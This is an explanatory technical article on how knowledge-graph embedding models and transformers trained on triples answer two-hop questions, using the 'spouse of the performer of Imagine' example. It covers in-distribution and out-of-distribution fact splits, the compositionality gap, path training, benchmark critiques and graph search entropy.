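# Two-step question answering by models trained on knowledge-graph triples

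## What a two-step question asks of a model trained on triples

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts called triples, or atomic facts, each made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. The fact that John Lennon performed the song "Imagine" becomes (Imagine, performer, John Lennon), and his marriage to Yoko Ono becomes (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). In a drawing of the graph, entities are points and each triple is an arrow from head to tail, labelled with the relation. Real graphs are very large. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) puts Freebase, a graph that volunteers helped to build, at about 40 million entities and 637 million facts.

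Knowledge graphs are also incomplete. Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its rules made that entry mandatory. A missing triple is therefore only weak evidence that the fact is false, since often nobody entered it. Knowledge-graph completion is the task of predicting missing triples. Given (Imagine, performer, ?), a model predicts the tail, and given (?, performer, John Lennon), it predicts the head. The model may be a set of vectors, one for each entity and relation, or a language model that reads a triple as a three-word sentence and predicts the last word.

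"Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is a two-hop question because answering it means following two triples in a row. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the tail of the first triple and the head of the second. The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset contains 82,020 questions of this type built from the public knowledge graph Wikidata. Models trained on triples often get such questions wrong, even when they complete both triples correctly.

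It helps to treat a relation as a function, so that performer(Imagine) = John Lennon and the two-hop answer is spouse(performer(Imagine)). This only works if each relation has one answer per head, so *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses only triples whose tail is the only one or the best known. The restriction matters even in this example, because Lennon married twice. Alternatively, the answer can be the set of all entities that the two relations reach from the starting point.

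### Three ways to leave John Lennon out

Papers on this subject call the bridge entity implicit, latent or unnamed, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Every two-hop question refers to its intermediate entity by description instead of by name. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the phrase "the performer of Imagine" refers to John Lennon without naming him. Yang and colleagues call such a phrase a descriptive mention. Replacing it with his name leaves the one-hop question "Who is John Lennon's spouse?"

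In latent, or implicit, reasoning, the model has to produce "Yoko Ono" without first writing the name of the bridge entity, John Lennon, or any other intermediate step. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with chain of thought, where the model writes its intermediate steps before the answer. The difference is large in practice. A model that first writes "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" has turned a two-hop question into two completions of single triples, with the bridge entity now in the text. Putting both facts into the prompt also makes the question easier, since the model can read them instead of recalling them from its weights.

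Finally, the bridge entity can be missing from the two-hop part of the training data, meaning that no two-hop training example runs through it. A typical two-hop example doesn't name the bridge entity. For instance, the input (Imagine, performer, spouse) has the target Yoko Ono, and Lennon's name appears in neither. If the training set includes (Imagine, performer, birthplace) with the target Liverpool, the model has had at least some practice at getting from a song to Lennon and on to a fact about him. If no two-hop example runs through Lennon, he appears in the training data only as the subject or object of single triples.

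A test can leave Lennon out of both the question and the output even though the training set contains a hundred chains that pass through him. Good accuracy on that test is weaker evidence that a model can compose facts in general than the same accuracy on questions whose bridge entity never served as a bridge in training.

### Three tasks under one description

"Multi-hop reasoning over a knowledge graph" covers at least three tasks, and success at one of them does not imply success at the others.

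One task is to fill in a missing link whose relation already has a name. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on the triples of an incomplete graph. They then tested the models on absent triples that follow from the present ones by rules of this sort, with ten candidate tails to choose from. The inference takes two steps, but the query, (A, grandfather, ?), has the same form as a query about any other triple. The training data also contain other triples with the composed relation, from which the model can learn which pairs of relations correspond to "grandfather".

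A two-step question can be written as a chain of two relation symbols, (Imagine, performer, spouse, ?). No single symbol stands for "spouse of the performer", and with 200 relations, giving every ordered pair its own symbol would take 40,000 new symbols. *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (Guu, Miller and Liang, 2015) calls such a chain a path query and treats knowledge-graph completion as the special case of a path with one relation. Going from one relation to two is a small step in that formalism but a bigger one for a language model trained only on three-symbol strings, because even the format is new. In training, the symbol after "Imagine" and "performer" was always an entity, and now it is another relation.

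The remaining task is to answer a question in ordinary language, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recognise the relations in the wording, which now puts the second relation first and the starting entity near the end. Names may also take up several tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), whereas the symbolic experiments give each entity one. A model trained on web text may also have seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together often enough to take a shortcut, which means reaching the right answer without using the bridge entity.

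Researchers use the same term for these different tasks. Wang, Tan and colleagues use "implicit reasoning" for the grandfather task, while *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for chains of two relation symbols. A model could do the first task well and still be unable to answer (A, father, father, ?).

### Facts met alone and facts met in combination

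The cleanest experiments use made-up graphs, because the experimenter then knows exactly what the model has seen. One set-up in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 triples leading from each entity to other entities chosen at random. That gives 40,000 triples and, since each triple can continue in 20 ways, 800,000 two-hop chains. The training set includes all 40,000 triples as single facts, but its two-hop examples come only from chains in which both triples belong to a chosen 95% of the triples.

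Triples that also appear as part of two-hop training examples are called in-distribution (ID) facts, and those that appear only on their own are called out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. Despite their name, OOD facts are in the training data, and the model can usually recall them perfectly, but it has never had to combine them with other facts during training.

Each of the two steps can rest on either type of fact, so there are four types of test question. The names below list the first step's type of fact first. The last column gives the expected number of chains of each type under a random 95:5 split of the graph just described.

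| Test type | (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) | (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) | Expected chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ID | also met in two-hop examples | also met in two-hop examples | 722,000 |
| OOD-ID | met only alone | also met in two-hop examples | 38,000 |
| ID-OOD | also met in two-hop examples | met only alone | 38,000 |
| OOD-OOD | met only alone | met only alone | 2,000 |

The training question about Lennon's birthplace would make the performer triple an ID fact. A training question about the spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song, would do the same for the spouse triple. Even when both triples are ID facts (the ID-ID case), the test question is left out of training, so the model has been trained on two-step questions that use each fact but not on one that combines them.

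Wang, Yue and colleagues tested only the two pure types, ID-ID and OOD-OOD. Ye and colleagues added the mixed types, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four under the names Test-II, Test-OI, Test-IO and Test-OO. (One passage in Ye and colleagues spells out Test-OI as "ID-OOD", but their definition and results put the first hop first.) The mixed types help show which hop causes a failure. In both studies that used them, the models eventually answered questions with an OOD fact in the first hop but kept failing when the OOD fact was in the second. An ID label does not show whether the fact served as a first or a second hop in training, which Ye and colleagues found also matters.

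Papers differ in how they separate ID from OOD. Wang, Yue and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; and Zhang and colleagues split by fact, within one graph whose entities appear on both sides. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, split by entity. They build two graphs of 500 entities each that share 50 relations but no entities, and train on all the triples from both graphs but on two-hop examples from only one. No chain crosses between the graphs, so the mixed types cannot arise.

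The entity split is also the stricter test. When 5% of the facts are OOD and 20 triples lead out of every entity, almost every entity still acts as a bridge in some two-step training example, even if the tested facts appear in none. No entity in Fu and colleagues' untouched graph acts as a bridge in training. They describe their design as following the protocol of Wang, Yue and colleagues, but that protocol divides the facts of a single graph. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reportedly also holds out 5% of the facts within one graph. OOD accuracies from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

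A model trained only on triples, as in ordinary knowledge-graph completion, sees no two-hop examples. Every fact is therefore OOD, and every two-hop question is of the OOD-OOD type, the hardest of the four cases. The definition in *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives the same result, since it counts a composed fact as OOD when no training path ever used its component facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) studies this situation directly. Its models normally receive no composed examples, and the starting entities, bridge entities and answers form three separate sets.

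A graph with "father" and "grandfather" triples includes the results of composition as a separate relation. A model trained on such a graph still sees only triples, and the graph's facts are still OOD in the sense above, but the model gets some evidence that pairs of facts can be combined. Random graphs like those of Wang, Yue and colleagues provide no such evidence unless the experimenter adds two-hop examples.

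### The compositionality gap

A model may answer a two-hop question wrongly because it lacks one of the two facts. To exclude those cases, researchers take only the two-hop questions for which the model gives both facts correctly when asked for each separately, and measure the share that it answers wrongly. This share is called the compositionality gap.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 two-hop questions. It gets both single facts right for 150 of them, but answers only 60 of those 150 correctly as two-hop questions. It fails to combine the facts in the other 90, so the gap is 90/150, or 60%. The remaining 50 questions are excluded. Dividing by all 200 would give 45%, which is a different quantity, and short verbal definitions of the gap do not always make the denominator clear.

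Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), that work tested the GPT-3 family of language models with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall one at a time. The result that drew most attention, as Wang, Yue and colleagues describe it, was that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured newer models and found that the gap does narrow with size, though with diminishing returns.

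Models can improve a good deal while the gap stays constant. If a larger model recalled both facts for 180 of the 200 questions and answered 72 of those correctly, it would get twelve more right than the smaller model, but its gap would still be 60%. The gap also doesn't show how the model reached its correct answers, some of which may come from shortcuts. In the experiments with made-up graphs, the model usually recalls every triple, so the gap is the error rate on two-hop questions.

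### How a fact travels through a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers, and much of the argument about them depends on where in the network a fact is available.

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a token's path through the layers as a residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Biran and colleagues found that on two-hop questions, the MLPs play a larger part than attention in promoting the token that the model predicts. After the final layer,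 the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every possible next token. The whole process, from input tokens to scores, is called a forward pass.

Within a single pass, information can therefore move only up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. Attention in a given layer reads the earlier positions as they stand at that same depth, so it cannot use what higher layers will compute about them.

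When the model is given (Imagine, performer, spouse), attention at the position of "performer" can bring in "Imagine", and the lower layers can retrieve John Lennon, so the hidden state there comes to represent him. Attention in a later layer can then carry this representation to the position of "spouse", where the layers above have to retrieve Yoko Ono. In the English sentence, the positions are different but the route is similar. Biran and colleagues found that the model retrieves the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine", where the description is complete, and the answer at the final word, "is".

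For the single triple (John Lennon, spouse, ?), Lennon's name is in the input, so the model can look up his spouse in its lower layers. In the two-hop question, a representation of Lennon appears only partway through the layers, as a hidden state, so the lookup has to happen higher up. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the lower layers is not automatically available in the upper ones. A written chain of thought avoids this difficulty because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is processed from the first layer like any other input token.

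## How vector models of a knowledge graph follow two relations in a row

For years, people usually completed knowledge graphs with embedding models, which learn a vector for each entity and a simple operation for each relation. Like transformers, these models can complete both triples needed for a two-hop question and still answer the question wrong, and their arithmetic is simple enough that we can see why.

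### From one addition to two

TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, represents each entity and each relation as a vector. A triple is plausible if the head's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the tail's. To complete (John Lennon, spouse, ?), the model adds the two vectors and ranks all entities by their distance from the result. In training, it compares each true triple with a false one, made by swapping the head or tail for a random entity, and adjusts the vectors until the true triple fits better by a fixed margin. Each entity has the same vector whether it is the head or the tail, so when two triples are chained, the second starts from the point where the first should end.

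A bilinear model represents each relation as a square matrix. To score a triple, it multiplies the head's vector by the relation's matrix and takes the dot product of the result with the tail's vector. A higher score means a more plausible triple.

Guu and colleagues pointed out that both models can follow a path of relations without any new parts. To find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", TransE adds the vectors for "Imagine", performer and spouse, while the bilinear model multiplies the vector for "Imagine" by the performer matrix and then by the spouse matrix. Both models apply the second relation directly to the vector produced by the first, without looking up the entity nearest to that vector or identifying John Lennon as the performer.

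Suppose TransE places "Imagine" at (1, 1), Lennon at (3, 1) and Yoko Ono at (3, 3), and represents the relations performer as (2, 0) and spouse as (0, 2). (This example ignores TransE's requirement that entity vectors have length 1.) Adding performer to "Imagine" gives (3, 1), which is Lennon's position, and then adding spouse gives (3, 3), which is Ono's.

Learned vectors fit the triples less exactly. Let performer be (2.3, 0.2) and spouse be (0.3, 2.1), with Paul McCartney at (4, 1) and his first wife, Linda McCartney, at (4, 3).

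| Query | Lands at | Distance to right answer | Distance to closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Imagine, performer, ?) | (3.3, 1.2) | 0.36 (John Lennon) | 0.73 (Paul McCartney) |
| (John Lennon, spouse, ?) | (3.3, 3.1) | 0.32 (Yoko Ono) | 0.71 (Linda McCartney) |
| (Imagine, performer, spouse, ?) | (3.6, 3.3) | 0.67 (Yoko Ono) | 0.50 (Linda McCartney) |

The model completes both triples correctly but wrongly answers the two-hop question with Linda McCartney. The error in each step is too small to change the answer on its own, but together the errors put the result closer to Linda McCartney than to Lennon's spouse. Replacing the result of the first step with Lennon's actual vector before adding the spouse vector would give the right answer.

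In a simple bilinear example, "Imagine" has the vector (1, 0), Lennon (0, 1) and Ono (−1, 0). The performer matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the spouse matrix has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the row vector for "Imagine" by the performer matrix gives (0, 1), Lennon's vector, and multiplying that by the spouse matrix gives (−1, 0), Ono's vector. The dot product of this result with Ono's vector is 1, with Lennon's 0 and with that of "Imagine" −1.

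Multiplying matrices gives the correct answer to every two-hop question over stored triples if each entity has its own coordinate and each matrix records which triples exist, because the bilinear score then counts the paths from start to answer. Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, proved a version of this for a wider class of queries. But such a model needs as many dimensions as there are entities, and it only stores the graph. Practical models use far fewer dimensions because compressing the entities lets them guess missing triples, but the compression also makes the vectors inexact, which introduces errors.

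### Errors along a path, and training on paths

Guu and colleagues measured how much this matters on extracts of two graphs. One came from WordNet, a graph of relations between word senses, with 38,696 entities, 11 relations and 112,581 training triples. The other came from Freebase, with 75,043 entities, 13 relations and 316,232 training triples. They trained each model on single triples and then continued training on paths made by random walks through the training graph. This gave about 2.1 million training examples for WordNet and 6.3 million for Freebase.

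The table gives the models' scores on path queries before and after path training. Mean quantile is the average percentage of wrong candidates that rank below a right answer, so random ranking scores about 50. Hits@10 is the percentage of right answers ranked in the top ten. The diagonal model is a bilinear model whose matrices are zero off the diagonal.

| Model | WordNet, mean quantile | WordNet, hits@10 | Freebase, mean quantile | Freebase, hits@10 |
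|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 84.7 → 89.4 | 43.6 → 54.3 | 58.0 → 83.5 | 25.9 → 42.1 |
| Diagonal | 59.7 → 90.4 | 7.9 → 31.1 | 57.9 → 84.8 | 23.1 → 38.6 |
| TransE | 83.7 → 93.3 | 13.8 → 43.5 | 86.2 → 88.0 | 45.4 → 50.5 |

The bilinear model trained on single Freebase triples had a mean quantile of 49.3, no better than guessing, on queries of two or more steps whose triples were all in the training data. Yet it scored 85.3 on single triples it had never seen. Path training raised its multi-step score to 82.1. But without path training, TransE scored 85.3 on the same Freebase queries, and the bilinear model scored 96.9 on WordNet. Whether single-triple training is enough therefore depends a lot on the model and the graph.

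Guu and colleagues attribute the error that builds up over several steps to the training objective. Once the right tail scores higher than the wrong ones by the margin, training no longer moves it closer to the point the model predicts, and the remaining distance carries over as error into the next step. Path training applies the same objective at the end of the whole path, so it adjusts the vectors to work after several operations. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because when Guu and colleagues added a term to single-triple training that directly penalised the remaining distance, path scores didn't improve at any strength they tried.

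Later work also found that doing well on single triples doesn't guarantee doing well on paths. *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) compared a version of its model trained only on single links with one trained on a mixture of query types. On FB15k, a Freebase extract, the single-link version put the right answer in the top three 81.2% of the time on single-link queries, against 77.9% for the mixed version, but only 26.2% of the time on two-hop queries, against 40.7%. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that training on queries beat training on single links for all three types of model they tried, although their averages include queries that intersect several conditions.

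In the terms of the previous section, path training supplies two-hop examples. The random walks are drawn from the whole training graph, so most triples can appear inside a path and become ID facts. The gains are therefore little evidence of how a model handles facts it has seen only as single triples.

### Where the geometry breaks down

Some failures come from the operations themselves, and more training examples can't remove them.

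A relation with many tails is hard for TransE because head plus relation gives a single point, and all the right tails must lie near it. When Bordes and colleagues tested tail prediction on FB15k, the right tail was in the top ten 66.7% of the time for relations where many heads share a tail, but only 19.7% of the time where one head has many tails. A second hop makes this worse because each possible bridge entity has its own tails. In FB15k-237, a cleaned-up version of FB15k, Ren and colleagues counted an average of 13.3 answers for single-link test queries and 131.4 for two-hop ones. They therefore represented a query as a box instead of a point. Each relation shifts the box and can enlarge it, and the entities inside are the answers. On two-hop queries in FB15k-237, the box model did modestly better than a point-based model, placing 24.0% of right answers in the top three compared with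 21.3%.

Marriage causes a different problem because it runs both ways, as *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) notes. If Lennon + spouse is close to Ono and Ono + spouse is close to Lennon, then twice the spouse vector must be close to zero. TransE can satisfy this only by making the spouse vector almost zero and placing spouses at nearly the same point. The second hop then barely changes the position, and Lennon himself becomes a leading candidate for his own spouse. The worked example avoided this by storing the marriage in only one direction. *RotatE* (2019) replaces addition with rotation, so it can represent marriage as a half-turn, which returns to the start when repeated.

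Addition also ignores order. TransE gives the same point for a person's parent's spouse and for the same person's spouse's parent, who is an in-law. Diagonal matrices and rotations in a plane have the same defect. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) uses parent and spouse as an example of relations whose order matters, and adds reflections to the rotations to tell the two orders apart. *NagE* (2020) argues more generally for relation operations whose result can depend on order. Full matrices already allow this. In the bilinear example above, performer is a rotation and spouse is a reflection, and applying them in the wrong order takes "Imagine" back to itself instead of to Ono.

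### Searching for the bridge entity from outside

An alternative is to stop at the halfway point and find out which entity is there. Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors*, did this with a method called Continuous Query Decomposition (CQD). They trained a model called ComplEx, a relative of the diagonal bilinear model that uses complex numbers, on single links only. For a two-hop query, the search works as follows:

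1. It asks the model to score every entity as the tail of (Imagine, performer, ?) and keeps the best few, between 4 and 256 depending on the dataset.
2. It puts each of these candidates into a new query, such as (John Lennon, spouse, ?), and asks the model to score the possible tails.
3. It combines the two scores for each route, by multiplying them or by taking the smaller one, and ranks the answers.

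If the model scores Lennon 0.8 and McCartney 0.5 as the performer, and scores each man's link to his wife 0.8, then multiplying the two steps gives Yoko Ono 0.64 and Linda McCartney 0.40. Choosing specific entities after the first step prevents its error from carrying over into the second, and keeping several candidates helps with relations that link one entity to many others.

On FB15k-237, the search put right answers to two-hop queries in the top three 28.8% of the time, against 24.0% for Query2box, which had trained on multi-hop queries. But this doesn't mean that a model trained on triples had learned to compose them. The trained model only ever completes single triples. A separate program holds the query in already decomposed form, decides which triple to complete first, remembers the candidates, feeds each one back as a named head and combines the scores. This resembles chain of thought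 more than latent reasoning, since the bridge entity comes out of the model and goes back in as input. (TransE gets some outside help too, because its designers supply the rule that a second relation means a second addition.)

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a version without named candidates. It adjusts a vector for the bridge entity until the two triples together score as high as possible, even if no real entity has that vector. With the same trained link predictor, two-hop accuracy was 21.3% on FB15k-237, compared with 28.8% using named candidates, and 45.4% on FB15k, compared with 77.9%.

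The search also records its candidates, which can reveal correct answers reached for the wrong reasons. When the question was which international organisations contain Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality, the search ranked four correct organisations at the top but reached them through the wrong country. This can happen because many countries belong to the same organisations.

Combining scores has its own weakness. A link predictor learns to rank the tails within each query, so its scores for different queries may not be on the same scale. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small add-on that rescales them. It needs complex queries for training, but only 1% of the examples of a single query type.

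### How much of this the benchmarks measure

The usual benchmarks hide some of a graph's links and test models on queries whose answers depend on at least one hidden link. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, counted the hidden links each answer requires. In FB15k-237, 98.1% of two-hop query-answer pairs required only one hidden link, and 1.9% required two. In NELL995, a graph that a program extracted from web text, the split was 97.6% to 2.4%.

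Few two-step test questions require a model to predict both links, largely because of how researchers build the tests. If they hide 10% of links at random, a two-link chain has an 18% chance of losing exactly one link and a 1% chance of losing both. The tests exclude chains with no hidden link, so only one in 19 of the remaining chains requires two predictions. The true share is lower because an answer counts as needing only one prediction if any route to it has just one hidden link.

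Overall scores almost entirely reflect the easy cases, in which only one link is missing. Gregucci and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, multiplied by 100. CQD scored 13.2 on all two-hop queries in FB15k-237, 13.3 on those with one missing link and 3.5 on those with two. Other methods' scores also dropped when both links were missing. Giving links from the training graph the maximum score in effect let CQD look them up. This raised its overall score to 15.0, slightly above those of several more elaborate models.

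Gregucci and colleagues also built rebalanced benchmarks, which according to *CQD-SHAP* (2025) contain 10,000 two-hop pairs of each difficulty. CQD's two-hop score on the rebalanced FB15k-237 is 4.4, below the simple average of 13.3 and 3.5, which is 8.4, so the new sample is probably harder in other ways.

A crude baseline comes close to these scores. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) replaced the starting entity with "anything" and ranked answers mainly by how many paths of the right type reached them. In the running example, this baseline ranks people by how many songs lead to them through performer and then spouse, ignoring that the question is about "Imagine". On two-hop queries in the rebalanced FB15k-237, it scored 4.0, while five trained methods scored between 4.4 and 5.2. On a benchmark about predicting future events, it beat three of the five. The trained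 methods' top answers overlap little with the baseline's, so they are doing more than counting paths.

These findings weaken the claim that link predictors or query models can infer chains of missing facts, which the scores of Arakelyan and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues had seemed to support. They weaken the evidence on composition itself less, because a query with one known link and one missing link still requires a model to join the two, unless it can look up the known link in the graph. The benchmarks also leave out queries whose links are all known, which are the ones that matter for the compositionality gap. Guu and colleagues tested those queries separately, so the critique does not affect their finding that a bilinear model could train on every triple in a path and still do no better than chance.

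## Language models trained only on triples: filling in missing links

A language model can also complete a knowledge graph, but unlike TransE, it has no built-in rule for what a relation does. It only learns to predict the next symbol in a string. If it fills in a link that was missing from its training data, it must have used other triples, and some researchers take this as evidence of multi-step reasoning.

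In the main study of this kind, Wang, Tan and colleagues examine how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model needs to infer new facts from stored ones without a chain of thought. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* and then at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 under its present title.

### Training on triples and nothing else

Wang, Tan and colleagues used the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of language models, in thirteen sizes. The smallest has two layers and 0.3 million parameters, and the largest has 32 layers and 1.3 billion. Each model started from random weights.

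The real graph in the study is FB15k-237, with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. A random number replaces each name, and the model reads it digit by digit. A triple listing *American History X* among Netflix's drama films becomes "1254, 22, 765". Because the numbers are random, the model can't guess from them that one entity is a film and another a genre.

The study also uses two English formats. GPT-4 writes a sentence for each triple in one, and a template supplies the wording in the other. The template example puts the film before the genre, so the tail comes before the head when a model processes the text from left to right. English names also restore clues that the random numbers remove. Wang, Tan and colleagues expect these clues to reduce the number of parameters needed, because entities with related names can share information.

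The test uses 1,000 unseen triples with ten options each, so random guessing scores 10%. The study also measures test loss, which is low when the model gives the correct tail a high probability. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the ten options. A model that grows more confident in its wrong answers can therefore have a much higher loss with almost the same accuracy.

Wang, Tan and colleagues train on FB15k-237 for about 30 passes, which they justify by pointing out that ordinary text also states the same fact many times. However, the number format repeats the same string each time, without the varied wording of ordinary text.

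### When a larger model does worse

On FB15k-237, larger models always fitted the training triples better. On the unseen triples, test loss fell as models grew and then rose again, and accuracy dropped slightly beyond a certain size. According to the 2025 version, too many parameters can impair reasoning because the model memorises too much.

The later version instead looks for the smallest model that can reach the best test loss with early stopping, which keeps the model as it was when it performed best during training. Small models can match the best loss of larger ones if they train for long enough. The optimal size is then the minimum needed to reach that loss. A larger model wastes parameters but need not perform worse if training stops in time.

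This interpretation seems safer. The models were trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation, so the rise in loss on the right of the U may be partly due to the training settings. In experiments on made-up graphs, the optimal size shrank as training continued and settled after about 4,000 steps. The best loss and accuracy stayed about the same regardless of training length, which suggests that the graph limits them.

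### Graphs grown from rules

FB15k-237 doesn't guarantee that a held-out triple follows from the others. Wang, Tan and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which it does:

1. A program draws random rules, each of which derives one relation from a chain of two to four others. "A father's father is a grandfather" would be a rule of length two.
2. It uses the rules to define types of entity, which limit the relations that can lead into and out of each entity.
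3. It builds a small starting graph with an instance of every rule, then adds entities one at a time. New links tend to go to entities that already have many, as on the web.
4. At intervals, it searches the graph for triples that the rules imply and adds them.
5. It samples the training triples and sets aside test triples that follow from them by the rules.

The standard graph has 10,000 entities, 100 relations, 50 rules and 100,000 training triples. Half of these triples are deducible, meaning a rule implies them. Wang, Tan and colleagues then changed one property at a time.

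| Property varied | Range | Optimal model size | Best performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training triples | 10,000 to 100,000 | rises | improves |
| Rules | 5 to 50 | little change | peaks at 20 rules |
| Relations | 10 to 100 | rises | improves |
| Deducible share | 10% to 90% | rises, then levels off | improves, then levels off |
| Entities | 1,000 to 10,000 | rises | worsens |

The last row comes from simpler graphs with ten relations and five rules, whose number of triples grew along with the number of entities.

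A program given the rules could answer almost every test question on any of these graphs, because the training triples always imply the answer. The models' best performance varied with the graph, so they were not simply applying the rules. One reason, which Wang, Tan and colleagues acknowledge, is that when there are few rules and relations, a model can learn to predict a relation from correlations rather than from any of the intended rules.

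### Bits in the graph and parameters in the model

To predict the optimal size, Wang, Tan and colleagues define graph search entropy, which measures how much information a random walk through the graph can produce:

H(G) = N_e (log λ + H^r(G))

N_e is the number of entities. The other two terms measure the uncertainty in each step of the walk, first about the entity it will reach and then about the relation it will follow.

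λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a row and a column for every entity and a 1 wherever a triple links the row's entity to the column's. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the number of possible walks by λ. If every entity has eight outgoing links to different entities, λ is 8 and log λ is 3 bits, the information in a choice among eight equally likely options.

The relation term is

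H^r(G) = −Σ_i ρ_i Σ_j S^r_ij log S^r_ij

where ρ_i is the share of time that the walk spends at entity i, and S^r_ij is the probability that it leaves i by relation j. The walk is the one with the greatest possible entropy, which makes all long routes between the same two entities equally likely if they have the same length. If the eight links from each entity use four relations, two links each, then every relation has a probability of one quarter and H^r is 2 bits.

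With 1,000 entities of this kind, H(G) = 1,000 × (3 + 2) = 5,000 bits. Across the made-up graphs, the optimal model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit, so the optimal size for this graph would be about 620,000 parameters, ignoring the intercept of the fitted line. The line accounts for 85% of the variation in optimal size (R² = 0.85). It also came close to the optimal size for FB15k-237, which wasn't used in the fit. That result is encouraging, but it comes from only one real graph.

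The inverse of the slope is 0.008 bits per parameter. Wang, Tan and colleagues compare this with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for storing facts, which is 250 times as high. They attribute the difference partly to reasoning being harder than memorising and partly to the two studies counting bits differently.

The number of bits per parameter depends heavily on how the graph's information is counted. The example graph has 8,000 triples, and specifying one tail among 1,000 entities takes about 10 bits, so writing down all the tails takes roughly 80,000 bits. Graph search entropy gives only 5,000 bits. A model with 620,000 parameters would hold about 0.13 bits per parameter by the storage measure, which is about 15 times less than 2, and about 0.008 by graph search entropy, which is 250 times less. The 0.008 figure is useful for comparing graphs under the same method,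 but it's a poor measure of how much harder reasoning is than remembering.

The study also offers a proof that the optimal size grows in proportion to graph search entropy. The proof assumes that entity names carry no shared meaning, that each parameter holds a limited amount of information and that a short list of coefficients can describe the likely tails for each head. To show that a model of the right size exists, it constructs a one-layer transformer that stores such a list for every head entity, looks up the relevant list and converts it into scores.

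That transformer never retrieves a bridge entity. The proof is about how much space the answers take up, and a model that simply stored them would satisfy it. The proof doesn't explain how a trained model finds an answer that was missing from its data.

### Adding up the paths between two entities

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, propose that a language model fills in a missing link between two entities by combining evidence from all the paths between them in its training data.

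Suppose the missing triple is (Rutgers University, country, ?). One rule goes from a university to its state and then to the state's country. If Rutgers has four neighbours in the graph, including New Jersey, and New Jersey has five, including the United States, a random walk follows this route with probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05. Another rule goes from a university to its president and then to the president's country of nationality. If the president is one of Rutgers' four neighbours and has two neighbours, including Canada, the walk reaches Canada by this route with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125.

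Adding these probabilities without weights would make Canada the answer. But a president's nationality is poor evidence of where a university is, so that rule should count for less. With a weight of 2 for the state rule and 0.4 for the president rule, the United States scores 0.10 and Canada 0.05. In general, the score of a candidate tail is

S_w(e₂ | e₁, r) = Σ_h w_r(h) P(e₂ | e₁, h)

where h runs over the possible rules, P is the probability of reaching e₂ from e₁ by that rule, and w_r(h) is the rule's weight for the missing relation r. To set the weights, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each relation to recognise linked pairs from their path probabilities. They then turned the scores into probabilities with a formula that greatly magnifies small differences. In this example, it makes the United States about 148 times as likely as Canada.

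They compared these predictions with those of a small transformer trained from scratch, with one token for each entity and relation. Its training text was random walks, each written as triples in the order the walk followed them. They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

They did this on the two smallest of their five graphs. The transformer's predictions were always closer to the weighted sum than to the unweighted one. On Countries, a graph with only two relations, the transformer's accuracy converged to that of the weighted sum. On UMLS, a medical graph with 49 relations, it consistently did better than either sum. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that the transformer also adjusts each rule's weight depending on the head entity, whereas their formula uses one weight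 per relation.

So the transformer behaves somewhat like a method that adds up paths, but this doesn't show that it works that way inside. The paper proves that the divergence between the predicted answers can be no larger than the divergence between the underlying rule weights. But two systems can give the same answers while relying on quite different rules, so similar answers are weak evidence of similar rules. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues call their account one of many valid explanations.

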